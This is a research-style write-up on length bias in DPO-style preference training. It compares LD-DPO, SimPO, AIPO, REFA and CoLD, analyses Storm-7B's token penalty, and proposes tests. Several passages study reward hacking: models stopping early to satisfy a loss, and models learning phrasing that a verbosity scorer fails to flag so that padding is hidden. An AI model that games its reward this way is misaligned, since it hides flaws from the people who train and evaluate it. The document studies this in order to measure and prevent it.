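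### Changing how the loss counts tokens

The method in the last column of the table, LD-DPO, keeps the preference labels and adds no term for length. It counts the extra tokens of the longer answer at a discount. If the shorter answer has $k$ tokens, LD-DPO replaces the log-probability of each answer with

$$\sum_{t \le k}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + a\sum_{t > k}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

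where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. When a 300-token answer competes with a 200-token one, its last 100 tokens count only in part. With $a = 1$, this is DPO.

Liu, Bai and colleagues justify the discount by showing that the derivative of the DPO loss is larger for the less probable answer of a pair, which is usually the longer one. But they differentiate with respect to the answers' probabilities, and the effect cancels in training, where the gradient is taken with respect to the model's parameters and puts the same weight on both answers' log-probabilities. A simpler reason may be that a longer answer has more tokens and so contributes more terms to the gradient.

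LD-DPO had the highest LC win rate in all six settings, averaging 3.6 points above DPO with answers 8 to 39% shorter. The comparison with the length penalty favors LD-DPO, because its developers tried ten values of $a$ but only one value of $\alpha$, 0.05, for the penalty.

The best values of $a$ for the three chat models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Entirely ignoring the tokens beyond the rival answer's length gave worse results, so those tokens evidently contain some of what makes the longer answer better. A flat penalty per token applies equally to that useful content and to padding.

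SimPO divides by length instead. It has no reference model and scores an answer $y$ by $A(y)$, its log-probability divided by its number of tokens. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[A(y_w) - A(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the lead that the chosen answer should have. A long answer has a low total log-probability simply because it has many tokens, and the average removes this disadvantage. Meng and colleagues report that without the division the model writes longer and worse answers. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an LC win rate of 44.7% with answers of 1,825 characters, compared with 40.3% and 1,837 characters for DPO.

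This good behavior didn't last over repeated rounds. Shen and colleagues compared several losses in iterative training, with hyperparameters tuned for each, and SimPO produced much longer answers than the others. Dividing by length corrects how the loss scores an answer, but it doesn't stop a ranker from repeatedly ranking the longer answer higher. Results from a single round therefore don't reliably predict how a remedy will work in a procedure like Storm-7B's.

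Shen and colleagues' own method, AIPO, gives a pair more weight if the reference model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. It does this by subtracting an extra $c\beta s$ inside the logistic function, where $c$ is a small constant and $s$ is the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. AIPO also adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

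Short answers tend to be more probable, so AIPO gives shorter winners more weight, as LR-DPO does, but much more gently. The answers in Shen and colleagues' data had an average log-probability of −0.27 per token, so 100 extra tokens would lower an answer's log-probability by about 27. With $c = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a pair won by the longer answer would start with a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.12 under Storm-7B's penalty. Even so, AIPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an LC win rate of 46.2%, with answers averaging 1,977 characters. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 29.6%, but its answers averaged 2,423 characters, so the gentle correction didn't fully control length for that model.

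Shen and colleagues found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length in iterative DPO, while two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct had severe trouble. Storm-7B also descends from Mistral-7B, which may partly explain why its answers nearly tripled in length without a penalty.

### Learning to stop early

A model can also shorten its answers just by ending them sooner. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) warn that SimPO and similar losses may encourage this. Later tokens in coherent text tend to be easier to predict, so the average log-probability per token rises with length. The loss pushes that average down for rejected answers, and a model could lower it by cutting poor answers short without learning what is wrong with them.

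Gupta and colleagues conjecture that length and predictability are linked and support this with measurements on two models, but they don't count truncated answers. Their warning about early stopping also seems at odds with Shen and colleagues' finding that SimPO's answers grew longer in iterative training. Early stopping may be the main risk when a model trains on a fixed dataset, and growing length the main risk when it trains on its own answers, but nobody has tested both in one experiment.

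REFA penalizes the token that ends an answer, in proportion to how many tokens shorter the answer is than the longest answer to the same prompt. Over three rounds of iterative training, the LC win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 52.2%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 34.1% after the first round to 52.7%. But the raw win rate reached 60.3%, and its lead over the LC win rate widened from 1.3 points to 8.1, which suggests that the answers were getting longer. With the opposite setting, which encourages the model to stop, answers became shorter and the LC win rate was highest at a moderate strength.

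The warning doesn't apply directly to Storm-7B, whose loss doesn't divide by length, but a related shortcut is possible. The penalty gives most weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won, and the easiest difference to learn between a short and a long answer on the same subject is where to stop.

In Liu and colleagues' sample answers about teaching a cat French, six of Storm-7B's ten tips also appear in the unpenalized model's first list, including the clicker and the advice to consult a professional. Storm-7B's answer is roughly the unpenalized answer cut off after that list. Removing the repetition that followed is an improvement, but the remaining text is no denser. Storm-7B's answer about the moon still begins by announcing a detailed explanation and ends by repeating its main points.

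### Length bias in newer reward models

A length penalty is needed only if the ranker overvalues length, and recent work suggests that rankers now vary widely in how much they do. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers took 33 reward models and removed the part of each score that length predicts. The models' average result on RewardBench rose by 3.11 points, so the bias was common and harmed accuracy.

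*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the bias appears under so many training methods because a reward model has to compress everything about an answer into one number, and length is easier to capture in that number than conciseness.

Reward models can also be biased toward shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be very short or very long. A language model expanded correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model scored the padded versions higher than the originals, while some of the best recent ones scored them lower. If one of those recent models ranked the training responses, a token penalty like Storm-7B's would add to an existing overcorrection, and training would favor answers that are too short.

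### A reward model for verbosity

To penalize verbosity itself, Liu and colleagues propose replacing the length margin with a verbosity margin, following the MODPO recipe, but they haven't tried it. With $v(x,y)$ as a learned score for how much padding an answer contains, the loss for a pair would be

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha\,[v(x,y_w) - v(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer because it includes a necessary step. Under the current penalty, the pair starts with a weight of 0.12. If $v$ correctly showed no padding in either answer, the weight would be 0.5, as in DPO. If the 100 tokens were a second summary, $v$ would be higher for the chosen answer and the weight would fall.

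A reliable $v$ would be hard to obtain. Raters would have to judge which words an answer could do without, which depends on what the reader already knows. If GPT-4 supplied the labels, its bias toward long answers could carry over into the score. A learned score, unlike a token count, can also contain errors that training exploits. A model might learn phrasing that $v$ fails to recognize as padding, which would hide verbosity even better than before.

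*CoLD* (2025) comes close to this proposal in a narrower field. It corrects reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution and tend to favor long steps. From each score it subtracts a fixed length penalty and a small learned module's estimate of how much of the score is due to verbose style. The fixed penalty is a safeguard, because the learned module can become unreliable on steps much longer than those it was trained on. The same combination might suit chat models, with a small token penalty backing up a verbosity score. Pairs like those in *One Bias After Another*, a brief and a padded version of the same correct answer, could supply some of the training data.

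### Measurements that would decide the question

The weights of Storm-7B and its starting model are public, so one test needs no further training. A researcher could collect brief and padded versions of a few hundred correct answers and compute how much training raised the log-probability of each version. Neither model should have written the texts, which avoids the artifact in Park and colleagues' figure. If Storm-7B's training had weakened the preference for padding, the brief versions would have gained more, whereas a larger gain for the padded versions would mean that the preference survived the penalty. The test would still need a baseline, because a longer text has more tokens on which the two models can differ. Padded and brief versions of answers to unrelated questions could provide one.

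The same pairs would show whether Starling-RM-34B gives padded versions higher scores. If it scored them about 2 points higher per 100 extra tokens, the penalty of 0.02 would be the right size. If the gap were smaller, the penalty would also discourage useful text.

Counting the padding in finished answers would test whether it has changed form. Borisov and colleagues' benchmark does this for questions that have a minimal sufficient answer, and one could run it on both models in an afternoon. On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, one could count repeated points, opening lines that only announce the answer, and closing summaries. Storm-7B's answers are about 50% longer than its starting model's, so it would be especially informative to measure how much of the added text is repetition.

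Two further tests require someone to repeat the training. In the first, people could compare penalized and unpenalized answers of about the same length without knowing which is which. They could also compare Storm-7B's answers with unpenalized answers cut off at the end of the first list, to check whether the penalty mainly taught the model to stop. The second test is to train Storm-7B for a fourth round with $\alpha$ set to zero. If the reward model still favors length, answers would probably grow somewhat whether the penalty had removed verbosity or hidden it. But if they returned to several thousand characters within a small part of the round, much faster than they grew in the original unpenalized run, the tendency toward length must have persisted under the penalty.
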